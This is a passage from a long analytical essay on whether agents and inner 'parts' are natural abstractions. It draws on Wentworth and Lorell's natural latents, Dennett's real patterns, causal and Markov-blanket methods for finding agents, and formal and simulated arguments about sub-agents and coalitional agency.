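*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the idea precise for *latents*, quantities that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what she does observe. Suppose the dieter finds a bent coin and flips it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The latent is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads.

*Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the two batches have in common. If she already knows that the bias is 70%, the morning's flips can't help her predict the afternoon's. *Redundancy* means that she could work out the latent from either batch alone. A thousand flips of this coin reveal its bias to within about three percentage points, so she could lose the morning's results and hardly miss them. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the batches and $\Lambda$ for the latent, the conditions are

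$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. One flip of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows for some error. The bias has to be rounded because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

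Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If every bias from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, someone who sees only the second batch has on average just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Their main theorem implies that someone who knew only the bias would have at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

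The theorem is that if a learner can recover something from each batch separately, she can also recover it from whatever mediates between the batches. This is because any information the batches share has to pass through whatever explains why they are alike.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the flips, but Alice thinks in terms of the bias and Bob in terms of the coin's shape. If Bob's concept explains everything the batches have in common, he has enough information to work out Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that this is guaranteed only if Alice's concept is a natural latent. Bob might simply memorise the first batch, which trivially explains everything the two batches share. He can then work out Alice's concept only if it is recoverable from the first batch alone. He might equally have memorised the second batch, so her concept has to be recoverable from that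 one too.

Many systems have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated, but nobody can work out a quantity from one brother's height that accounts for the whole correlation. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same parts and to make the same predictions about those parts.

### From coins to agents

Agents seem to have roughly the right structure. One can combine Wentworth's ideas with older ones from philosophy into the following argument:

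- An agent leaves many traces of one goal, and the goal explains what the traces have in common.
- Other learners observe the traces but never the goal.
- Assuming a goal lets them describe the traces much more briefly.
- So learners of many kinds will form the concept of an agent, even without a module built to detect agents.

A colleague might see the dieter take the stairs, order soup and turn down birthday cake at work throughout March and April. The dieter's goal is the latent variable, and the two months are the two batches.

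Redundancy holds fairly well if the batches are long. Suppose she skips dessert at 80% of lunches when she is dieting and would skip it at 40% otherwise. One skipped dessert favours the diet by only 2 to 1, but skipping 24 in 30 favours it by about 23,000 to 1. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier essay on the same mathematics, objected that nobody can tell from a single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog. Wentworth granted that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, and called the problem an active topic of research. Similarly, a single action may not be enough to identify a goal. Someone who buys flour may be planning to make a cake, a loaf or glue, and only a larger sample of her behaviour shows which.

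Mediation is harder to satisfy. In both months the dieter takes the same bus, hates mushrooms and has little money, so a colleague who knows her goal can still use March to predict April. All her stable characteristics together connect the months, and the two conditions don't single out her goal among them. The goal stands out more when her circumstances change. If she moves to another city on 1 April, her bus route and café change, and her goal explains more of what stays the same.

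Something can also look like an agent without having one goal. Wentworth's example is an ideal financial market. Nobody can trick such a market into giving away money, so standard theorems seem to imply that it has consistent preferences, like a single rational trader. But its preferences can depend on past trades. Suppose its traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The number of Apple shares they would now accept for one Google share depends on which traders became rich through the trades in between. The market as a whole therefore has no fixed preference between the two companies, and a person with competing parts might have none between cake and thinness.

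The claim that learners never observe goals is also not quite true. The dieter may say she is on a diet. Her remark is only another trace, and could be a lie, but remarks like it can teach a child that people have such goals. The child may also know her own wants more directly than other people's. If she forms the concept of an agent from her own case, people may agree about agents because their minds are alike, and a very different learner might disagree.

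### How much a goal compresses

Suppose the colleague records 20 of the dieter's choices between a pastry and a savoury cracker. Without any theory, each choice takes one bit to record. If he assumes that she is trying to lose weight, and she picks the cracker 90% of the time, he needs an average of 0.47 bits per choice, because predictable choices take fewer bits to record. Noting that she has this goal takes one more bit, so the total falls from 20 bits to about 10.4.

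But the note "usually picks something savoury" would save exactly as much without mentioning a goal. The two descriptions predict different choices when the café changes its menu and the sweet snack is now fruit and the savoury one deep-fried cheese. She now picks the fruit nine times out of ten. Over ten choices, a colleague who still expects her to want something savoury needs about 30 bits, because nearly every choice surprises him. One who assumes that she wants to lose weight needs about 4.7. Goals therefore compress behaviour better than habits only if the learner sees the same agent in varied circumstances.

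The learner also has to store general rules for how goals lead to actions. If the rules took 1,000 bits to store and saved about ten bits per person observed, the savings would equal the storage after about 100 people. A child soon meets that many. An animal that meets few others may do better with crude cues, like a chick's preference for things that start moving by themselves.

### Whether different learners would converge

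Even if all the premises were true, it wouldn't follow that learners converge. Wentworth and Lorell prove that one learner's model contains the information needed to reconstruct another's concept, but that information could be scattered across the model. They give only informal reasons to expect learners to form the concept itself. A learner with limited capacity should favour the smallest summary that connects its observations. One that can't rely on any single observation should favour whatever it can recover from many of them. In the interview with AXRP, Wentworth points out that a learner could in principle scramble everything it takes in, unscramble it at the end and still act perfectly, so good performance doesn't require tidy concepts. He also says his mathematics didn't yet address which learners would converge.

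The argument also has a gap between one person's goal and the general concept of an agent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the concept "dog" by comparing large random groups of dogs. Any thousand dogs show roughly what dogs are like, and someone who knows that learns little more about one group by studying another. A thousand agents might include people, mice and companies, which have much less in common. If all they share is that they pursue goals, the concept of an agent may be natural but have fairly little content.

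Some evidence suggests that different learners converge on the same concepts. Children learn words from one or two examples, although each word could have an enormous number of meanings. Even a picture made of nine black or white squares can take 512 forms, so there are $2^{512}$ ways to divide those forms into apples and everything else. Wentworth argues that children must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word. He and Lorell also cite evidence that artificial neural networks contain many concepts humans recognise, and that different networks tend to develop similar internal representations. But people share most of their biology, and the networks learned largely from pictures and text that people made. None of this evidence is about agents in particular. Many deaf children come to understand false beliefs late, which suggests that watching people may not be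 enough to learn the full concept of an agent.

Convergence wouldn't show that people lack a module for detecting agents, either. If a concept helps almost every animal predict others, evolution may well have built some of it in, and evidence from newly hatched chicks suggests that it did. The argument can at most show that a learner could acquire the concept without such a module.

### Dennett's real patterns

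Daniel Dennett had already argued that compression makes it reasonable to think that goals and beliefs exist. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, she assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, as when she trusts an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the *intentional stance*, she treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should want and believe in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer predicts its moves best from the intentional stance, by asking which move would be good for it.

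In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian has to calculate the paths of countless particles to make the same prediction, and is amazed that the human did it with so little information. Dennett argues that a Martian who couldn't take the intentional stance would miss something real, because the husband would arrive with wine whichever of several roads and shops he chose.

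*Real Patterns* (1991) explains what "real" means here. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but physicists have good reasons to refer to it, unlike the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock Dennett has ever lost.

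Dennett allows that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there may be no fact about who is right. On his view, then, a pattern can be real even if learners don't converge on it. Wentworth's hypothesis is stronger because it requires different learners to find the same pattern.

### Finding agents by changing the consequences

Researchers have also tried to turn the idea into a procedure that could find agents without relying on human intuition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which is close to the definition used here.

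The simplest example is a mouse in the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change either probability and see whether the mouse adapts.

| World | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
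|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The ice reverses its direction 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that has had time to learn about the new conditions should head left after either change and right after both. The experimenter can then test whether it wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square. If she makes the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop adapting to the ice. The devaluation experiments on rats use similar logic.

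Kenton and colleagues use a rock to show why the changes matter. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an observer could describe its behaviour very briefly by saying that it aims to stop the water. But the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. This counts against any definition under which a system is an agent if a goal compresses its actual behaviour, such as one proposed by Laurent Orseau and his colleagues. Like the change of menu at the café, the rock example suggests that a goal must also compress what the system *would* do if its circumstances were different.

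A thermostat fails the test too. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. The same reasoning may apply to the bacterium *E. coli*, which Wentworth often discusses. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and when the concentration falls it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say it is looking for food, although their equations contain no goals. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium with this rule would presumably still swim towards it, and only natural selection could change the rule.

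The number of agents the method finds depends on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a common design for learning machines, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the model includes the predictions, the method finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction from the critic and a critic whose goal is accuracy. If the model leaves them out, the method finds one agent whose goal is reward. Both descriptions are accurate. But the method is clearly wrong when two agents share a goal, such as a person and a robot that is trying to help her, because it treats them as a single agent.

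The method is hard to use in practice because the experimenter must be able to change each part of the system separately, and the agents must notice each change and respond optimally. Few systems outside a computer meet these conditions, though repeatedly moving a cat's food is a rough version of the experiment.

### Finding agents by their boundaries

Another approach is to look for the boundary between an agent and the rest of the world. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives her no more information about the outside. This is the mediation condition again, with the boundary as the latent. The dieter's blanket might consist of her senses and muscles, because her thoughts and the cake affect each other only through them. The neuroscientist Karl Friston popularized the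 idea, and Andrew Critch uses an approximate version of it in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to define the boundaries of living things.

In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke described a program for finding such boundaries in unlabelled recordings, a project he calls Unsupervised Agent Discovery. It works in five steps:

1. Discard the variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into clusters that share a lot of information.
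3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing for a small leak.
4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensors, actuators or internal states.

Zarncke tested the program on data from his own simulations, in which a few simple controllers shared an environment. If the controllers interacted or competed for the same resources, the program quickly merged them into one agent. It also merged agents that behaved identically, so a row of solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way would count as one agent. The program put variables that rarely changed in the wrong place, and Zarncke had to redesign his controllers to avoid them. Causes missing from the data could also hide the real boundaries. He doesn't claim that the program can find agents in real-world data.

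A boundary isn't enough for agency anyway. As *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out, a rock has a fairly clear boundary too.

| Approach | What identifies an agent | What the user must supply | A known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Goals and beliefs predict its behaviour well | An observer who can work out what it should do | Even a thermostat counts as a very simple believer |
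| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | It adapts when the consequences change | Suitable variables and the ability to change them | It merges agents with a shared goal |
| Zarncke's search for boundaries | A cluster of variables has its own Markov blanket | Long recordings of everything relevant | It merges agents that interact |

The mergers matter for any search for agents inside one brain, where almost all the parts interact and many serve the same goals. If either method found only one agent in a brain, that would be weak evidence that the brain contained only one.

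Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* gives a deeper objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, and in a model of basic physics the variables describe what happens at each place and time. Suppose the dieter will have left the office by six o'clock if her sister calls, and will still be there otherwise. Then no fixed set of places surrounds her, and only her, at six o'clock in both cases. Nearly every agent has this problem, because nearly all of them move in response to events. To add a variable for "the dieter, wherever she is", a modeller would already have to have found the agent, so he wouldn't need the blanket.

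Wentworth replied that a blanket can be made of more complicated quantities, such as the temperature of her skin wherever her skin happens to be. Demski accepted this and added a correction to his post, but he thinks the change may have a drawback. In a causal model, a researcher can say which parts of the boundary carry information in and which carry actions out, but she may not be able to do so if the boundary is an arbitrary function of the physics. One reader suggested mapping the physical model onto a simpler causal model that preserves the effects of interventions. That might work, but the choice of simpler model would then largely determine what counts as an agent.

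There is also a circularity, because a learner seems to need to know which movements are an agent's before it can learn what they have in common. Readers of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised the same problem about dogs. Wentworth answers that two definitions can depend on each other without being empty. A clustering program, for example, can guess some groups, work out what the members of each have in common, use that to improve the groups, and repeat until the groups stop changing. A learner could alternate in the same way between grouping movements and inferring goals. It would still need to choose which features to compare, and Wentworth relies on most choices producing much the same groups.

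### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

A summary is useful only to someone who wants to predict something. The pressure of a gas seems useless to an observer who only wants to predict where one particular molecule will be. If so, abstractions depend on the learner's goals, and learners with different goals may not converge on the same ones.

Wentworth thinks the observer has less choice than this suggests. Small errors in her measurements grow so quickly that, unless she started with extraordinary precision, she will soon know no more about the molecule's position than she could infer from the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. He accepts that abstractions depend on what a learner can perceive, but he expects capable learners to converge anyway, partly because they can extend their senses, as people did with thermal cameras. Learners also often don't know in advance what they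 will need to predict, so they have a reason to learn concepts that help with many tasks.

This is convincing for pressure but much less so for "kosher animal", which few people would invent unless they followed Jewish dietary law. "Agent" seems closer to pressure, because any learner has a reason to predict things that might eat it, rob it or help it. But a creature so slow that a human lifetime passed in an instant might notice cities spreading without ever forming a concept of the people in them. Learners with different concerns might also disagree about whether companies and bacteria are agents. They are more likely to agree about people and mice than about such borderline cases, and the parts of a mind are at best another borderline case.

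### Convergence and correspondence

Steven Byrnes thinks that people reliably learn the concept of the Active Self although nothing corresponds to it. Wentworth expects learners to converge because of structure in the world. These claims are compatible, because a concept can depend on real structure and still misdescribe it. For example, almost everyone who sees a rainbow forms the concept of a coloured arch some distance away, and a camera records the same arch. This happens because raindrops bend and reflect sunlight in a regular way. But there is no arch in that place, and two people a few metres apart see light from different drops.

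Learners can also agree because they share a flaw, as people do when they see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. Agreement is better evidence about the world when the learners have little in common, so agreement among humans alone is fairly weak evidence.

For the Active Self, the real structure may be that people's deliberate behaviour is organised around goals. Wentworth's argument supports a concept that tracks this regularity, but not the uncaused inner chooser that Byrnes rejects.

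Even an accurate natural latent needn't correspond to a separate part of the system. People could infer from the similarities among trees of one species that something carried the information they shared, long before biologists identified the carrier as DNA. The temperature of a gas can likewise be measured from any large portion of it, but no single molecule carries the temperature, because it is a property of many molecules together. Mediation and redundancy hold at least roughly in both cases. So if the dieter's goal turned out to be a natural latent of her behaviour, it could be like a genome, with a carrier that neuroscientists might find, or like a temperature, which belongs to no single part.

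## Whether ordinary inner parts pass the test for real agents

We can also use mediation and redundancy, the two conditions on a natural latent, to test the parts that people report. Suppose the dieter has an "anxious part" that becomes active on some social occasions. When it does, she hunches her shoulders, remembers her cousins laughing at her and keeps away from the food. If the part is a good abstraction, an observer should be able to infer that it is active from any one of these signs (redundancy), and knowing that it is active should explain why they occur together (mediation).

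### Persons and parts as abstractions

Whole people meet both conditions very well. A friend can recognise the dieter from her face, her voice on the phone or her handwriting, and once he knows who she is, he isn't surprised that this face comes with this voice. A baby, a dog and a face-recognition program can all tell her apart from other people. The signs also stay together for decades because they all come from one body.

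An anxious part would be harder to recognise. Suppose it is active on a quarter of the dieter's social occasions, and that each of the three signs appears 80% of the time when it is active and 10% of the time when it isn't.

| What the observer knows | Chance that the part is active |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% |
| She is hunching her shoulders | 73% |
| She is also avoiding the food | 96% |
| She is also remembering her cousins | 99% |

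With these numbers, one sign is only a rough guide, but two are enough for most purposes. The example assumes that mediation holds exactly. She avoids the food on 28% of all occasions and on 61% of those when she is hunching her shoulders. But if the observer already knows whether the part is active, seeing whether she is hunching doesn't help him predict whether she will avoid the food.

Mediation could easily fail in real data. If she hunches and avoids the food mainly in crowded rooms, the crowd explains part of the connection between the two, so hunching will still predict avoidance for an observer who knows only that she is anxious.

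Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the part is an agent. Drunkenness also explains why slurred speech and an unsteady walk occur together, and an observer can often recognise it from either, but it is a state of the whole person and has no goals of its own. The anxious part could be a state like this.

To test whether the part is even a good abstraction, researchers would need to follow people for months and record all three kinds of sign many times a day. A sensor could measure posture, participants could report which memories had just come to mind when prompted by phone, and location data could help show what they avoided. The researchers would look for recurring states in each record separately, then check whether those states occurred on the same occasions in all three. They would also have to compare the part with simpler explanations, such as the situation or a level of anxiety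 that rises and falls smoothly.

We can't answer this question from the trials of Internal Family Systems, because they measured whether patients improved. Ordinary mood diaries wouldn't answer it either. In a diary, one person describes herself, perhaps in words she learned from her therapist, so her answers could agree with each other even if her posture and behaviour followed a different pattern.

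### The formal case for sub-agents

Another argument for sub-agents is mathematical and starts from choices instead of symptoms. Economists usually describe a consistent chooser with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argues that some sensible choosers have no such function and are better described as committees.

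His example is someone who likes any topping better than plain cheese and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best of all. If he has pepperoni, he won't trade it for mushroom, and if he has mushroom, he won't trade it for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit him by leading him through a series of trades that ends where it began, because he never goes round in a circle. Wentworth describes him as two sub-agents, each with a veto:

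| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni sub-agent | Utility for the mushroom sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a trade if at least one sub-agent gains and neither loses. It therefore trades plain cheese for anything else, but it rejects any swap between pepperoni and mushroom.

Wentworth points out that this works for any finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The pizza eater's committee needs two members, but other preferences may need more. Mathematicians call the smallest number needed the *order dimension* of the preferences.

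The method also covers choices that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them. A committee can therefore represent her too. Human choices often depend on history, so Wentworth proposes that people behave approximately like committees of utility maximisers. If someone's preferences could be calculated from a complete map of the connections in her brain, he would bet on finding several negotiating optimisers rather than one, though he thinks neither picture is complete.

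The mathematics shows that a committee can describe such choices, but not that a committee makes them. It doesn't even determine the members' preferences. The pepperoni sub-agent in the table doesn't care about mushrooms. Suppose instead that it ranked the pizzas, from worst to best, as plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and that the other sub-agent ranked them as plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both. The new committee would accept and refuse exactly the same trades.

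A single eater could make the same choices. Suppose he values plain cheese at 0, either single topping at 1 and both toppings at 2, and trades only if he gains something. He will keep whichever single topping he has.

To tell the single eater from the committee, someone could offer the mushroom pizza with a few olives, which everyone likes, in exchange for the pepperoni pizza. The single eater would now accept, while the pepperoni sub-agent would still veto the trade. But a refusal wouldn't prove that the eater has sub-agents, because many people mind losing what they have more than they enjoy gaining something else. If losses count double, giving up pepperoni worth 1 counts as a loss of 2, which is more than the 1.5 gained from mushrooms worth 1 and olives worth 0.5.

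Vetoes also fit only some inner conflicts. A committee that can't agree leaves things as they are, which resembles procrastination but not a binge, in which a dieter eats the cake although part of her objects. Similarly, one of Wentworth's readers noted that thoughts seem more likely to win by having the most support than by unanimous agreement. Another suggested that only sub-agents strong enough to block a decision count as members. That would rescue the model, but someone would have to measure each sub-agent's strength independently of the choice being explained. Otherwise, the theory could explain any choice after the fact.

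### Why such sub-agents might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind about the argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell explain how Nate Soares convinced Wentworth that sub-agents with vetoes would usually do better by giving up some of those vetoes.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
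| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Random offers arrive to replace the current pizza, and either John or David can refuse. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

So they sign a contract. John will allow mushroom to become anchovy, and in return David will allow anchovy to become pepperoni. If each kind of trade then happens ten times, David gains 2 × 10 points from the first kind and loses 1 × 10 from the second. John loses 1 × 10 from the first and gains 2 × 10 from the second. Both are 10 points better off, and they end up with anchovy as often as before.

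The contract would be unfair if one kind of trade came up more often than the other. With 30 chances to turn anchovy into pepperoni and only ten to turn mushroom into anchovy, David would gain 20 and lose 30. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, the expected number of trades is again ten of each kind.

They argue that such contracts remain worthwhile whenever the group has such a gap, meaning that it prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. Once no such gap remains, a single utility function describes the group's choices, and the group has in effect become one agent. The eater in the earlier example has no such gap until someone offers him olives.

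Wentworth and Lorell call the argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and list several weaknesses. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they could foresee when they traded that an offer of pepperoni would come after the anchovy, they could accept both trades in turn without completing their preferences in advance. They also have to expect the same offers, and what a pizza is worth to them may change as the chances to trade it run out.

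Contracts can also be difficult to make, or impossible when the parties hide what they want. Later choices can't always make up for an earlier one. If a rescue boat had room for only one of John and David, neither would gain by agreeing to let the other take the place.

The merger argument raises a problem for theories of inner parts. A rule such as "cake only on birthdays", similar to the personal rules in Ainslie's theory, could serve both the dieter's wish for cake and her wish to lose weight. If sophisticated sub-agents had been bargaining inside her for twenty years, we might expect them to have reached an agreement. The conflict may have lasted because her sub-agents can't make or enforce agreements, or because she has no sub-agents. A hunger circuit, for instance, is too simple to make an agreement. So the merger argument counts most strongly against sub-agents that a therapist could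 negotiate with.

An IFS therapist might answer that this is why people need therapy. Wentworth and Lorell note that a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging the contract, and a therapist who helps a manager and a firefighter reach an agreement would be doing something similar. But the dieter may keep such an agreement because she has considered both of her wishes together, which doesn't require either wish to be an agent.

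*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more general condition for when an agent benefits from joining a group. Each agent has its own probabilities for what will happen and its own measure of how good each outcome would be. The group combines the probabilities by a weighted geometric average. An agent benefits exactly when this average shifts probability, relative to the agent's own probabilities, towards outcomes it likes. The paper also proves that every member of a group can benefit at once. Like the pizza examples, though, this mathematics assumes separate agents from the start, so it can't show whether a brain contains any.

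### Simulated learners with one module per need

Keeping needs separate may have a practical advantage, even if merged agents would trade better. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, tests this in simulation. The learners had to keep several bodily needs close to their ideal levels in environments that could change. A unified learner received one reward for its overall performance, while a modular learner had a sub-agent for each need, with its own reward and estimates of each action's value. The sub-agents competed to control a shared body.

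The modular learners explored without the programmers having to add random actions, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew. An earlier study of the same question, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), found that modular learners brought their needs into balance faster and kept them balanced better after a change.

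For example, a learner that has found plenty of food but no water may wander into new places while thirst controls its movements, and the sub-agent for food can learn what is there too. Another advantage is that each sub-agent has less to keep track of. If there are five kinds of object and each can be in any of ten places, a unified learner that stores every combination separately has to distinguish 100,000 situations, while five sub-agents that each track one kind of object need to distinguish only 50 in total.

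Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the principles behind this advantage may also explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". This may be true, but an advantage in simulation doesn't show that brains work this way. Evolution can only modify existing brains, and it often misses good designs. The result also depends on which unified learner the modular one is compared with. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a single learner that explored an unknown environment, found two resources and kept both needs in balance. This problem was simpler than the one Dulberg and colleagues set, so the result doesn't refute their comparison, but it shows that a body can meet more than one need without being divided into separate selves.

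Each sub-agent in the simulations also learned separately what each action was worth for its own needs. The evidence from mice suggests that learning is more shared, since hunger seems to change the influence of memories that the whole animal can use. To connect the simulations to brains, researchers would have to find mistakes that a modular learner makes and a unified one doesn't, and then look for these mistakes in animals or people.

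*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* fits a modular model to human behaviour to infer which rewards people are pursuing, and tests it by comparing their behaviour with that of a simulated learner given the same rewards. A standard model's calculations grow exponentially as the surroundings become more complicated, which is a good reason for a researcher, and perhaps a brain, to use modules instead. But a good fit would show only that people's choices look like a combination of several goals, and a single planner could also produce such choices.

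Other pressures might favour separate agents. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) gives the example of an animal that meets a predator and doesn't know how fast the predator is. If one part of the brain prepares to fight while another prepares to flee, the animal can act as soon as it finds out. Separate systems for finding food and hiding from predators would also limit the harm from a mutation that damaged one of them. These are plausible reasons for separate modules, but a module can prepare an escape without having a lasting goal of its own. The essay leaves open whether human brains contain sub-agents.

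### Parts as masks

Some people who know these theories well have concluded that the parts aren't there. Gordon Worley, who writes for the same online forum as Wentworth, felt like a rider trying to steer an elephant from the age of about ten until he was 30. He exhausted his willpower trying to control something that felt separate and partly independent. Later the division disappeared, and he came to see his mind as one process with inconsistent preferences, which he compares to gears in a box that sometimes turn together smoothly and sometimes grind.

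Worley compares parts to theatre masks. Keith Johnstone, a teacher of improvisation, described performers who put on a mask and seem to become its character, sometimes entering a trance and forgetting themselves. Worley thinks a mask lets a person express some of her preferences while the rest stay in the background. When the dieter speaks as her firefighter, she expresses her wish for relief, which her worries about her weight usually drown out. She could learn something true about herself this way even if she has no firefighter inside her.

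Worley also compares parts to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the paths of the planets. Epicycles gave good predictions even though the planets didn't move on them. He admits that his own model is harder to use, and doubts that it would help most people who want to change.

His experience alone can't settle the matter. It shows that a person's model of herself can change greatly, as it does for some meditators, but either of his models could have been wrong. The theory does suggest a test. If parts are masks, people should be able to create new ones on request. A researcher could ask volunteers to talk to a part chosen at random, such as one that cares about Tuesdays, and compare its answers with those of a part they had already reported. If the two sets of answers were equally fluent and predicted the volunteers' behavior over the following month equally well,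 that would be strong evidence for masks. If only the reported part's answers predicted anything, that part would have to reflect something more lasting, though that could still be a set of preferences.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AI, thinks a whole and its parts can correctly be described as agents at the same time. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he counts a system as an agent if a description of it in terms of goals and beliefs is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. By this standard, a company can be an agent, and so can its departments and the people in them. Kulveit also applies the idea to himself. He wants to reduce the risks from AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and he sometimes thinks of these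 desires as different parts.

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit argues that existing mathematics describes agents made up of other agents badly. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two companies. Theories of voting explain how individuals reach a joint decision or contract, but Kulveit wants a theory in which the group is itself an agent, like its members. The theory should be able to describe both a cult that takes away its members' ability to act for themselves and a family that strengthens it. He thinks people differ in a similar way, in that some have an inner dictatorship that suppresses most of their desires, while he tries to make his own desires cooperate.

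One commenter replied that a composite of agents is a very poor model of a human mind. He accepted that the brain has components with different abilities and tendencies, but said they aren't much like agents. In his view, the idea has been popular since Minsky among computer scientists rather than neuroscientists, and isn't very useful.

Kulveit allows that agents at different levels can differ in capability. His example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but much less than its members do. A mind could have the opposite arrangement, with a capable person and very weak parts. This answers the objection that brain components are too simple to resemble people, but not the objection that calling them agents is useless, which is the one that matters by Kulveit's own definition. To answer it, he would need to show that her behaviour can be predicted from a shorter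 description of the dieter's parts than of the dieter as a whole.

A review posted under *Hierarchical Agency* offers a small mathematical model of when agents form a larger one. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss a coin, each may be acting sensibly, because a player who expects the opponent to anticipate any fixed choice does best by being unpredictable. But no goal could make tossing two coins better than every other plan for the pair as a whole. If the pair preferred some result, it could choose that result, and if it had no preference, every plan would be equally good. So the pair has no goal of its own, even though each player does. The reviewer also thinks that a good general account of when agents form a larger one might let us treat human beings as single agents after all, even if they have parts.

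Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, goes further than Kulveit and proposes that cooperation among sub-agents makes something an agent. In *Coalitional agency*, he starts from an argument that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic until they serve one simple aim. This might not happen, partly because agents tend to protect their existing goals. A coalition would let several goals survive together.

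Critics object that a coalition is unstable because its members might pick a leader at random and obey it permanently, turning the coalition into an ordinary single agent. Ngo replies that choosing a leader this way is very bad for the members. Suppose eating cake is worth 1 to one sub-agent and 0 to the other, while refusing it is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Under a random leader, each gets 0.5 on average. If a small slice were worth 0.7 to each, both would do better by sharing power and agreeing on the slice. Ngo grants that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but he thinks that those that avoid this tend to overtake the rest.

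That is a good reply to the suggestion about leaders, but it doesn't answer Wentworth and Lorell. Their contract also benefits every member, and a single agent that valued both interests would choose the small slice too. Ngo agrees that his hypothesis needs much more mathematical structure. The hypothesis is also about what agents in general have to be like, so if it turned out to be right, researchers would have a reason to look for sub-agents in the dieter's brain but would still need to find them.

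### One agent with context-dependent preferences

The main alternative to the sub-agent model is a single agent whose preferences depend on where she is, how she feels and what she is thinking about. A comment on *Selection processes for subagents* explains how this could produce inner conflict. People can't hold a whole future in mind, so they react to individual thoughts, each covering only part of it. The dieter finds the party attractive when she thinks about the cake and unattractive when she thinks about her cousins. If each reaction also sets off plans, it is natural to describe the reactions as two people who disagree.

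A simple version gives every food one value, with weights that depend on the context:

$$V=w_{\text{taste}}\times\text{taste}+w_{\text{health}}\times\text{health}$$

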